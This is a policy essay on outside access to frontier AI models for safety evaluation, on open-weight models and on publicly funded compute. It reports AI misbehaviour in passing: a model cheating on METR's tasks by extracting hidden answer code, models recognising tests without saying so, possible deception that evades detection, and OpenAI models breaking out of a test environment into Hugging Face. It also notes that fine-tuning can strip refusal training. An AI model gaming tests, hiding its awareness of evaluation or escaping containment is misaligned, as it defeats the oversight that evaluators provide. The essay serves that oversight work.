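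The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to test Fable on its private questions because Anthropic would have kept them for 30 days. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announces that eligible customers can now use Fable without data retention, which should remove that obstacle for testers who qualify.

### From ordinary queries to internal activity

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts what an evaluator may receive into access to the model, information about the model, and time. Access to the model ranges from "black-box", where the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs, to "white-box", where the evaluator can examine everything inside the model.

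| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| After release only | The public model | Faults that users will meet | Abilities behind the filters |
| Black-box | Queries before release, sometimes with filters off or a version never trained to refuse | Dangerous abilities, ways around safeguards | Rare behaviour and secret triggers |
| Grey-box | Word probabilities, some internal activity, further training on the evaluator's data | Rarer behaviour, abilities that safety training had suppressed | Whatever the remaining internals would show |
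| White-box | All internal activity and the safety filters themselves | Hidden behaviour, signs of deception | How the company uses the model |

Black-box testing is weak against rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 replies, an evaluator who collects n replies will see it at least once with probability

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

which is about 10% for 1,000 replies and 95% for 30,000. A developer's cap on queries can therefore determine what an evaluator finds. Grey-box access helps because a model calculates a probability for each word it might write next. An evaluator who can read those probabilities can estimate how likely a dangerous reply is without waiting for one to appear.

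Sampling a model's outputs is very unlikely to reveal behaviour that depends on a secret phrase. If the phrase could be any five words from a list of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities. Someone who trained a model to be secretly loyal to a leader might hide the loyalty this way. Charnock and colleagues think that white-box access makes such triggers easier to find and that an evaluator without it would struggle even with all the training data. But in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The evidence for these methods comes from models whose weights anyone can download.

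A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that a deceptive model could behave well during a test and differently after release. Evaluators look for signs of this in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but this record may be incomplete. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 recognised tests at a significant rate and didn't always mention it. Anthropic could check the model's internal activity for this recognition. Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same, since otherwise they have to take the developer's word for what it found.

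Not all developers even let outside evaluators read a model's full chain of thought. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), of the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. They could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5, so anyone comparing the results has to allow for this difference.

Outside evaluators can learn things from a company's documents that they can't learn by testing its model. When a model fails to answer a dangerous question, its standing instructions may show whether it was unable to answer or was told not to. Training records show which dangerous subjects it could have learned about, and the company's own test results may reveal something the evaluators missed. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside examination of Anthropic's reasoning,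 agreed with the company that the model probably fell short of its threshold for helping to create new chemical or biological weapons. But the review said that testing of this kind would be too shallow for stronger models, and it asked for independent risk assessments.

A company's internal use of its models is the hardest thing for outsiders to see. Examining a model's weights would not reveal which employees can use a version without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues place a company's rules on employee access in the highest of their three levels of evaluator access, along with the model's full internals. Evaluators checking for concentration of control should probably get those rules at a much lower level, since a list of who may bypass the filters would expose far fewer trade secrets than the internals would.

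### The dispute over Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol

Anthropic's limits on AI research caused a public argument about who could still study its models. The company says in the system card that it set the limits to avoid speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. It describes the limits as narrow, covering work such as building pretraining systems or designing AI chips, and expects them not to affect most AI research.

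*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that much safety research is hard to tell apart from that work because it also involves training models. The day after the launch, the essay's author talked to many friends who did safety research. Almost none could tell whether their projects would trigger the hidden limits, so they were reluctant to use Fable. The author also worried that users can't report a false alarm they never see, so the limits could spread without anyone outside noticing.

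Making the limits visible solved that problem but caused more false alarms. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's apology for having "made the wrong tradeoff" and adds that he would rather the company dropped this category of refusals altogether.

Even a visible limit restricts what an evaluator can test. In the weeks after the launch, Apollo Research had no access to a version of Fable without the strict filters on AI research. It could test what the public could do with Fable, but not how good the underlying model was at AI research, which is the ability most likely to let one developer get far ahead of the others. According to Anthropic's system card, METR's testing supported the company's view that the model remained well below Anthropic's human engineers in AI research. But METR hadn't said publicly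 whether it could use the released model without the filters. Keeping access terms confidential might spare a developer many similar requests, but it also makes it hard for anyone else to object when an evaluator has too little access.

OpenAI gave METR more access and information for GPT-5.6 Sol, including a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire about risks (METR, 2026). METR set out to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) with those attempts left out, and over 270 hours with cheating counted as success.

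METR considered none of these figures robust. Although it had fairly generous access, it based its main conclusion, that the model wasn't significantly ahead of others, partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed model misbehaviour inside the company and reported it. But METR warned that a later model might seem better behaved only because it had learned to avoid detection. Ruling that out would require deep access to the company's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release test doesn't provide.

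Researchers without such a partnership get much less access. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, the program gives safety researchers free credits for the company's standard models, but no access to unreleased models and no exemption from its usage policy. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it described special access to the less restricted Mythos 5.1 for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but no equivalent for AI safety research. At first, only American organisations could get Mythos 5.1.

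### What the EU Code says

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains more definite promises. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models on the European market. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

Companies that sign the Code agree to have qualified outsiders test a model for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and to give them "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Access may include the model's internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards, "as appropriate".

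After release, a signatory also promises to give an adequate number of evaluators "adequate free access" to its most capable model on the market, the model's chain of thought, and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards against the risk in question. The Code lists self-improving AI as a source of loss of control, so this arguably includes a version of Fable without the filters on AI research. Apollo still might not get access to that version, because each company sets its own criteria for choosing evaluators, though it must publish them.

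A company can release a model without outside testing in two cases. The first is when the model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed a full assessment, which seems sensible for a minor update. The second is when the company searched early and found no qualified evaluators, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. In both cases, the company is the first to judge whether the exception applies.

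Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that they can meet their duties under the Act by other means, and that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties, including by getting access to models.

Much still depends on what "adequate" and "appropriate" mean. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access with a limited set of documents would meet the minimum if it included the chain of thought, a version of the model without refusal training and the 20 days. They concede that others could read the Code differently. The Commission also needs people who can use the access it obtains. The Code's lead drafters supported expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff and complained that nobody there had the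 job of following frontier AI developments.

### When the developer picks its examiner

Access before release has varied a good deal between companies. The table uses the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which relies heavily on the companies' own survey answers. The figure for Anthropic's testing time comes from Charnock and colleagues.

| Developer and model | Longest access before release | Least restricted version | Publication |
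|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About a week | Early version, safeguards not stated | By evaluators, after company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 2–3 weeks | No refusal training or filters | By evaluators, after company approval |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3–5 weeks | Filters off | By Google |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Over 5 weeks | No refusal training or filters | By evaluators, after company review |
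| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | No refusal training or filters | By evaluators after release, without approval |

Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba mentioned no outside testing for the models in the comparison. Google paid its evaluators and let them choose their methods, but its own staff rated how serious the findings were. It didn't name the evaluators, so readers couldn't ask them whether they agreed with the ratings. OpenAI's outside tests ended only after many of its employees had started using GPT-5, so the tests couldn't have prevented harm from use inside the company.

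How much a clean report should reassure the public depends on the evaluator and the time allowed. Suppose one model in five has a serious flaw, and a good evaluator with enough time finds 70% of such flaws. A clean report then lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to 7%. If the developer chooses a weaker evaluator, or sets a deadline so tight that the evaluator finds only 30%, a clean report lowers the chance only to 15%, though the two reports might look much the same to the public.

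A veto over publication makes it hard to interpret a missing report. Many models never get an outside test, so readers can't tell whether a report was blocked or no test took place. The veto doesn't make clean reports less reliable, because a model with a known flaw never gets a clean report.

METR disclosed in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. They informally understood that the review was only for confidential material, and METR didn't change its conclusions. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic's cuts to METR's October assessment show how much such a review can remove.

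A developer can also decline to invite an evaluator back. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, which removes one source of pressure, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have supplied it with model access and tokens. An evaluator that depends on being invited back has a reason to soften its findings. METR did publish the unflattering cheating rate, so there is no sign that it did so in this case. It also tests some public models, such as DeepSeek's, without their developers' involvement. This makes it harder for a developer to avoid scrutiny, but the results come after the decision to release.

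### Researchers without an invitation

University researchers could be more independent, but they often can't afford the work. Citing earlier studies rather than new measurements, Marciniak argues that groups without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems. Credits from cloud companies help, but he warns that they may steer researchers towards topics that suit the companies' platforms.

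Even testing a hosted model can be expensive. At Fable 5's price of $50 per million tokens of output, 30,000 replies of 2,000 tokens each would cost $3,000, which a university department could probably afford. If each test were a long task that produced a million tokens, the same number of tests would cost $1.5 million. Publicly funded computers wouldn't reduce that cost, because researchers can't run a closed model on them without its weights.

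Researchers also risk punishment, because trying to make a model misbehave looks a lot like misusing it, and the provider can close their accounts. The essay on Fable's hidden limits also quotes a clause in Anthropic's consumer terms against developing competing products. The clause mentions training any machine-learning model, and the essay's author thinks it is broad enough to restrict almost any AI research.

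Signatories to the EU Code promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, break the law on user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. But the promise seems to cover only evaluators whom the company has admitted, so a student or journalist testing through an ordinary account may not be protected. It is also doubtful that a researcher could enforce the company's promise in court.

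Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists a public disclosure policy and rewards for people who find weaknesses in its filters. These suit a researcher who has found a security hole much better than one who thinks the company has misdescribed its model, since the remedy for a misdescription is publication rather than a repair. Employees are the people most likely to know about misuse inside a company, but the Code's lead drafters considered the legal protection for whistleblowers inadequate too.

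### Reasons for refusal, and some answers

Developers have good reasons to limit the access they give evaluators. Evaluators can work out parts of a model's design from its word probabilities, and white-box access might let them recover some weights. Those who work for several companies may unintentionally carry ideas between them. A version of the model that never refuses could also help a dishonest evaluator carry out an attack. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time just before a release, when a company has the least to spare.

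These reasons are much stronger against sending out a copy of the weights than against giving an evaluator more time, and they hardly justify letting the developer veto an evaluator's conclusions. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could examine a model's internals through a restricted interface, so that the weights never leave the developer's servers. Evaluators could do more sensitive work in a secure room at the company, using temporary accounts that log every action. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries do this routinely, and they think grey-box access with substantial information is already feasible.

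That is a judgement they didn't test against a determined thief. Some of the more ambitious tools aren't ready either. Secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments that could let two parties work together without revealing their secrets, still need everyone to be online at once. But a company that already lets hundreds of employees use a model without filters would add fairly little risk by admitting ten well-screened evaluators.

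Government evaluators are another option, since they can handle classified material and don't need a developer's money. British and American government institutes both tested GPT-5 before its release. But government evaluators don't automatically have a legal right to test a model. The UK AI Security Institute tested unreleased Claude models through a collaboration with Anthropic, and it has no regulation to enforce if a company stops collaborating. A law could let officials set the timetable and appoint the evaluator, so that a developer couldn't choose a more lenient one.

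Such an evaluator would still be a poor check on the government that appointed it, for example if officials had arranged to have a version of a model for their own use. Evaluators from several countries would be harder to influence, but one government can still deny access to the other countries' evaluators. The British institute had tested Mythos 5 before its release, but the American order in June made no exception for an ally's safety testers.

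## Open weights and what they leave in the developer's hands

If the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had been testing a model whose weights it had already downloaded, the American order couldn't have interrupted the work. Publishing weights gives people the most durable access because nobody else can switch off a copy running on their own machines. But the developer keeps a good deal of control, and chip suppliers, cloud companies and governments hold much of the rest.

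### What a download transfers

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it, alter it and keep it. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), farmers in East Africa diagnose sick cassava plants with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. A company that runs a model itself also decides what to filter and how long to store requests. The developer can't change or retire a downloaded copy, which makes it a dependable base to build on, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) points out.

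This independence can matter in an emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off the attack. A model that no outside provider can filter or withdraw is clearly useful to a defender in that position.

Other powers stay where they were:

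| Power over the model | Who has it once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Running, altering and keeping this version | Anyone with enough hardware |
| Setting the legal terms of use | The developer, through the licence |
| Rebuilding the model from scratch | Usually only the developer, which keeps the training data |
| Building and publishing the next version | The developer |
| Supplying the chips | Chip companies, within export rules |
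| Serving people who have no chips | Cloud companies, which can compete with one another |

Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires. A few groups publish their data and code. The Allen Institute for AI does this for its OLMo models, which Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) classes as open source rather than merely open weights. Without the data, people can adapt a model but can't reproduce it. They can search the weights for a hidden loyalty, but they can't search the training material that might have put it there.

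Hardware is the most immediate obstacle. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. If each takes one byte, the model needs 2.8 terabytes of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so it takes 35 of them just to hold the model. At an invented price of $2 an hour per chip, renting them would cost about $613,000 a year. Moonshot charges $10 per million tokens of output for K3's successor, which is built on the same model. Ignoring input charges, a customer would have to generate about 61 billion tokens a year before renting the chips became cheaper. Compressing the weights to half their size halves the number of chips needed but usually lowers quality somewhat.

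Most small organisations will therefore use a large open model through a hosting company, which can read their requests and close their accounts just as Anthropic can. But several hosts can offer the same model, so if one host drops a customer, the customer can easily switch to another without having to get used to a different model.

### Whether openness weakens the largest firms

Many people value open weights mainly because they spread power. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that open release lowers barriers to entering the market, encourages competition, and lets more people take part in developing, evaluating and governing AI. For example, a start-up can build on K3 without having to raise the money to train a comparable model.

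David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in 2024 that "open" AI can entrench large firms. A firm that gives a model away may still own the data centres, set the technical standards and benefit from improvements that outsiders make for free. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which Widder co-wrote, uses PyTorch as an example. PyTorch is a free software toolkit, originally from Meta, that much of the field uses to build its models. Anybody may use such a toolkit, but whoever runs it influences which designs and working methods become the default.

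Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, compares releasing a model to outsourcing, in which a leading firm hands part of the production to others but still shapes the relationship. He is critical of the leading firms' power, but thinks their competition for technological leadership may let other companies learn from what they release.

Both sides could be right about different parts of the industry. The early publishers of open models should have kept their lead in downloads if openness mainly entrenches the firms that practise it, and lost it to newcomers if openness spreads power.

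### Five years of downloads from Hugging Face

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, tested something close to this using Hugging Face's records of every model download from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the nine authors work for Hugging Face, so the team had more precise records than the public can see. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. That left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of the total.

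Automatic software keeps downloading some old models without anybody using them, so for most comparisons the researchers counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. When someone downloaded an adapted model, they credited the person who adapted it in some analyses and the developer of the original in others. Paid annotators recorded details such as the training methods and whether the data was available for the 2,875 models that had been among the 200 most popular in any week.

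Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads, and the United States had over 60%. The paper gives two Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration scores for 2021, around 0.3 and 0.6, one for countries and the other for developers. The higher score is probably for countries, because the developers' score couldn't be that high if those three companies had at most 60% of downloads between them.

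Then Stable Diffusion, an image generator with open weights, came out in 2022, and thousands of people made adapters for it, small add-ons that teach a model a particular style. Downloads became much less concentrated. Companies' models fell from 69% of downloads in the period up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while individual users' models rose from 17% to 39%. By 2025 the three American companies had only a marginal share.

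Concentration began to rise again in 2025, this time because of Chinese companies. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese models had 17.1% of downloads and American models 15.8%. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models together had about 14%. Longpre and colleagues suspect a cycle in which a new technology spreads market share among more developers, and the leaders in the next technology then concentrate it again.

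These results count against the strongest version of the entrenchment argument, since the firms that dominated early open AI lost their position. But they don't show that control is now widely spread. The largest single source of recent downloads, at 16.4%, was a community that repackages other people's models to run on ordinary computers. It can decide which models are easy to use but has no say in whether Alibaba makes another Qwen. Unaffiliated users accounted for 33.8% of recent downloads and international online groups for 23.8%. Counting each of these two categories as one country gives a concentration score by country of about 0.23, while counting all their members separately gives about 0.06. The lower score is a more sensible measure of who can repackage a model, but neither measures who can train a new one.

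Download counts are also an imperfect measure of use, because a hobbyist who tries a model once counts the same as a company that hosts it for a million people. The median downloaded model had only 406 million parameters in 2025, although a few very large ones raised the average to 20.8 billion. The study is therefore better evidence about the wide use of small models than about the frontier, where Widder, Whittaker and West's concern about computing power applies most strongly.

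Openness declined over the same period. The share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to less than 40% by 2025.

### Prices and market shares

A cheap open model could restrain a closed provider even if few customers use it, because the provider's customers could threaten to switch. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies which found that open models cost 70–90% less than equally capable closed ones. One of the studies also found that open and closed models' shares of a marketplace moved with their relative prices and abilities, as one would expect if they were competing. But such a large price difference suggests that the restraint is weak, because if customers saw the models as interchangeable, closed providers would have had to cut their prices or lose the business.

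In his own research, Björkegren looked at 47 model releases and found that yields on long-term American government bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. Investors may expect the two kinds of model to affect the economy differently, though he allows for other explanations. Share prices of American technology firms would be more direct evidence of competition. They may have done worse around open releases, but he found these results too noisy to rely on.

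Figures for usage conflict. Closed models had about 80% of usage in the research that Brookings cites, but Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open, seven of them from China. Longpre and colleagues decided not to rely on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, because its users are a limited group and its figures favour models that are hard to reach elsewhere. Still, open models have clearly become a serious business. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. They describe a growing fear that cheap open models will reduce the leading companies' profits.

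Open models don't always stay cheap. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. In October, Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Once the weights are public, though, other hosts can undercut the developer if the licence lets them. TechInformed notes that Moonshot released K3 under a custom licence, so a host would have to read the terms before building a business on it.

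Mozilla's survey of developers gives some support to the critics' emphasis on infrastructure. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Of the 1,411 developers who named difficulties with open models, 27% mentioned the cost of computing and infrastructure, while 17% said the models weren't good enough.

### What Kimi K3 could do

The British and American results for K3's hacking ability come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the American counterpart of UK AISI.

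The browser test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model gets credit for each stage of an attack, from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code on the target. K3 scored 32% but never reached the final stage. The best closed models reached it on about 20 of the flaws. Because K3 was tested on only 41 flaws, its true success rate at that stage could still be as high as about 7%.

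The simulated company network has about 20 machines, and a human expert would need about 20 hours to break through it. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the previous best open model, and step 28.5 for the leading American models. Because K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. The simulation was easier than most real targets because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path deliberately built into the network.

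K3 is therefore a poor fallback for a security team that has lost access to a model like Mythos 5, but the loss is smaller for ordinary work. Mozilla reports that K3 scored 88.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol 88.8 on a test of computer tasks, though the figures come mostly from the companies. On professional work such as reports and analysis, K3 trailed Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 37% of direct comparisons.

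Misuse is different, because K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in these tests, and an attacker can keep trying. If K3 succeeds in one attempt out of ten and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes 90% at 22 attempts. AISI estimated that a run of the same simulation with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so 22 attempts at that price would cost about $1,000. Real defenders would probably notice some of the failures, but a criminal can move on to another victim. A 10% success rate is therefore more useful to a criminal than to a defender who needs a reliable tool.

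### How far behind open models are now

K3 is no longer the best open model. Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more of the later training that teaches a model to do tasks well.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap in days. He takes a broad index of ability and finds the first date on which a publicly available closed model reached the same score as an open one. These were the gaps when the weights came out:

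| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, including the 29 days since its release. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. A company that distrusts Chinese models, or expects its government to ban them, can use Ergo instead, but it is about three months further behind.

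The gap for any one model grows by a day every day. If Moonshot published K3's weights on schedule on 27 July, a company that still used K3 when K3.1 Pro came out 100 days later was 195 days behind. To stay close to the frontier, the company needs regular new releases, and it has no say in them.

Raschka compares only public models. He notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so an open-weight user is probably more than 93 days behind an insider at Anthropic.

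Open models may also lag closed ones by a different amount in hacking than in general ability. AISI found in July that the leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI doesn't assume that open models will be as quick to match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026, but the defenders' head start seems to be getting shorter.

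### Releases that nobody can recall

If an open model turns out to be dangerous, its publisher can only release a better version and hope that people use it. Users may also weaken the safeguards without knowing it. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on harmless data made models less safe.

Removing safeguards on purpose is easier still. Further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's training to refuse. "Unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, has failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Retraining the largest models takes hardware and skill that most people lack, but one capable group can do it and publish the altered model for everyone else.

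Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to last longer, because no one can trick a model into revealing what it never learned. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot tried something like this, removing material related to cyberattacks before it released K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, but the released model still solved nearly two and a half times as many tasks as K3, which solved 33.3%.

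K3.1 Pro probably wasn't a full test of filtering training data, because it started from K3 and the filtering can hardly have affected what K3 had already learned. An attacker with enough hardware might also restore some of the lost ability with further training. Even thorough filtering wouldn't stop a user from including a hacking manual in a prompt.

### Weighing openness against added risk

Tse and colleagues published their framework in November 2026. It is the work of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models. They apply it only to open models at or near the frontier and assess four factors. The deployment environment is where and under what supervision people will use the model. The threat sources are the people who might misuse it, from ordinary users to groups with a developer's resources. Enabling capability is the most a capable attacker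 could get out of the model after retraining it. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm.

A model crosses the threshold when the risk from the first three exceeds what resilience can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country that patches its software quickly and unacceptable in one that doesn't, even though people in both can download it. Tse and colleagues want a lower limit on dangerous abilities for open models than for hosted ones because nobody can supervise a published model.

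The result places a model in one of three zones. A developer may publish a green model in full, should stage or restrict the release of a yellow one, for example by starting with vetted researchers, and should hold back a red one. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, letting chosen security partners test it before widening access and finally publishing the weights. During the early stages, this is tiered access, and the developer chooses whom to trust.

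Another test in the framework is how much risk a release adds to what people can already get. This is reasonable, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is easy to get, but the result depends on which model is used for comparison. K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's hacking test. That looks like a large increase in risk over K3, which solved 33.3%, but it adds almost nothing to the risk from DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count. Closed models score higher, but their filters and monitoring make them a poor baseline for what an unsupervised attacker can do.

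Each developer can also justify its release by pointing to the previous one. If every new model is only 10% more dangerous than the best one already available, ten releases make the danger about 2.6 times as great. Tse and colleagues recognise this and recommend periodic reviews of the total danger, but they don't say who should stop the next release if it is too high.

The framework lists the spread of power as a benefit of openness, but sorts models into zones by risk alone. A model that would end one company's monopoly goes in the same zone as an equally risky chatbot released into a crowded market. The framework also leaves out the risk of losing control of AI, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release increases it. Developers are supposed to weigh added benefits against added risks when choosing how to release a model, but the framework gives no method for doing so and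 acknowledges that different people will reach different conclusions. In practice the developer makes the judgement, and Z.AI has an interest in rules that allow it to keep publishing.

### Developers who may stop publishing

Nothing obliges a developer to publish its next model. OpenAI promised in 2015 to encourage its researchers to publish their code, and it released its first language model openly. But it then released GPT-2 in stages and kept GPT-3 closed, citing the danger of misuse. Björkegren notes that some observers pointed out the secrecy began when the models became commercially valuable. OpenAI released open weights again in 2025, but not for its best models.

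Chinese developers could make the same choice, or the Chinese government could make it for them. The US government could also restrict the use of open models, though Mozilla reports that officials debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

American policy already affects the supply through chips. In July 2026, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Chinese companies could also rent such chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November, an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expected to need a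 year or more between major releases, twice as long as before, if it lost this access completely. With a year between releases, a model that was 64 days behind at release would be about 14 months behind when its successor appeared.

The other dispute is over distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The technique is common, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distillation on an industrial scale. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, and Chinese officials have defended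 it as standard practice.

If the American official is right, open models are less independent of the leading closed models than they look. Their developers would need accounts with the companies they compete against, and those companies can watch for suspicious traffic and close the accounts. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 did so badly at full exploits. A model trained on another model's answers gets few examples of tasks that the other model refuses.

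Closing these routes would slow Chinese developers down, as Washington wants. But it would also slow the supply of new open models to everyone else, including European companies that adopted open models after the June shutdown to depend less on Washington. These companies could keep using the models they had already downloaded, on whatever chips they could get.

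## Public compute and its dependence on suppliers

A company that has downloaded an open model still needs chips to run it, and a university that wants to train its own model needs far more of them. Public compute is computing power that a government funds for chosen groups of users. It can free those users from one AI company's prices and terms, but the government has to buy the computing power from a supplier and decide who gets to use it.

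### Four ways to provide it

Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, sort these programmes into four families, based partly on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts. They wrote for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies how AI affects society. The families differ in where the money goes, who owns the hardware and who chooses the users, roughly as follows:

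| Family | Who gets the public money | Who owns the machines | Who decides on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose machines | Supercomputer builders | The state, often through a national laboratory | The laboratory or a research council |
| AI machines | Makers of AI chips and servers | The state, a university or a partnership with companies | The programme's managers |
| Decentralised networks | Many smaller sites | Cities, universities or small companies | Each site, sometimes through a shared platform |
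| Vouchers | Commercial cloud companies | The cloud companies | Officials approve the user, who picks a provider |

General-purpose supercomputers are the oldest type of public compute. The US Department of Energy's machines are used for work ranging from weather forecasts to COVID-19 research. Governments pay a large sum upfront and plan to use the machines for five to ten years, so they can be stuck with a bad choice of hardware for a long time. Britain built its ARCHER2 supercomputer entirely from ordinary processors. Some people now consider that a mistake, because AI work mostly runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once.

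Machines built for AI avoid that mistake by using GPUs from the start, but they leave the government with fewer companies to buy from. Some of Davies and Vipra's interviewees warned that officials who ask specifically for AI hardware weaken their bargaining position.

In a decentralised network, public money supports many smaller sites. Chinese cities run data centres within a national plan, while India's Open Cloud Compute, a non-governmental project, connects small private ones. No single operator can cut off every user, but all the sites may still buy their chips from the same company. Nobody has yet tried such a network with very large investments.

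With vouchers, the government pays part of a user's bill at a commercial cloud. Some Chinese cities cut start-ups' costs by 40–50% this way. Vouchers spare officials from choosing hardware years in advance. But the government doesn't own the hardware, so the access ends when the funding runs out.

### The main programmes

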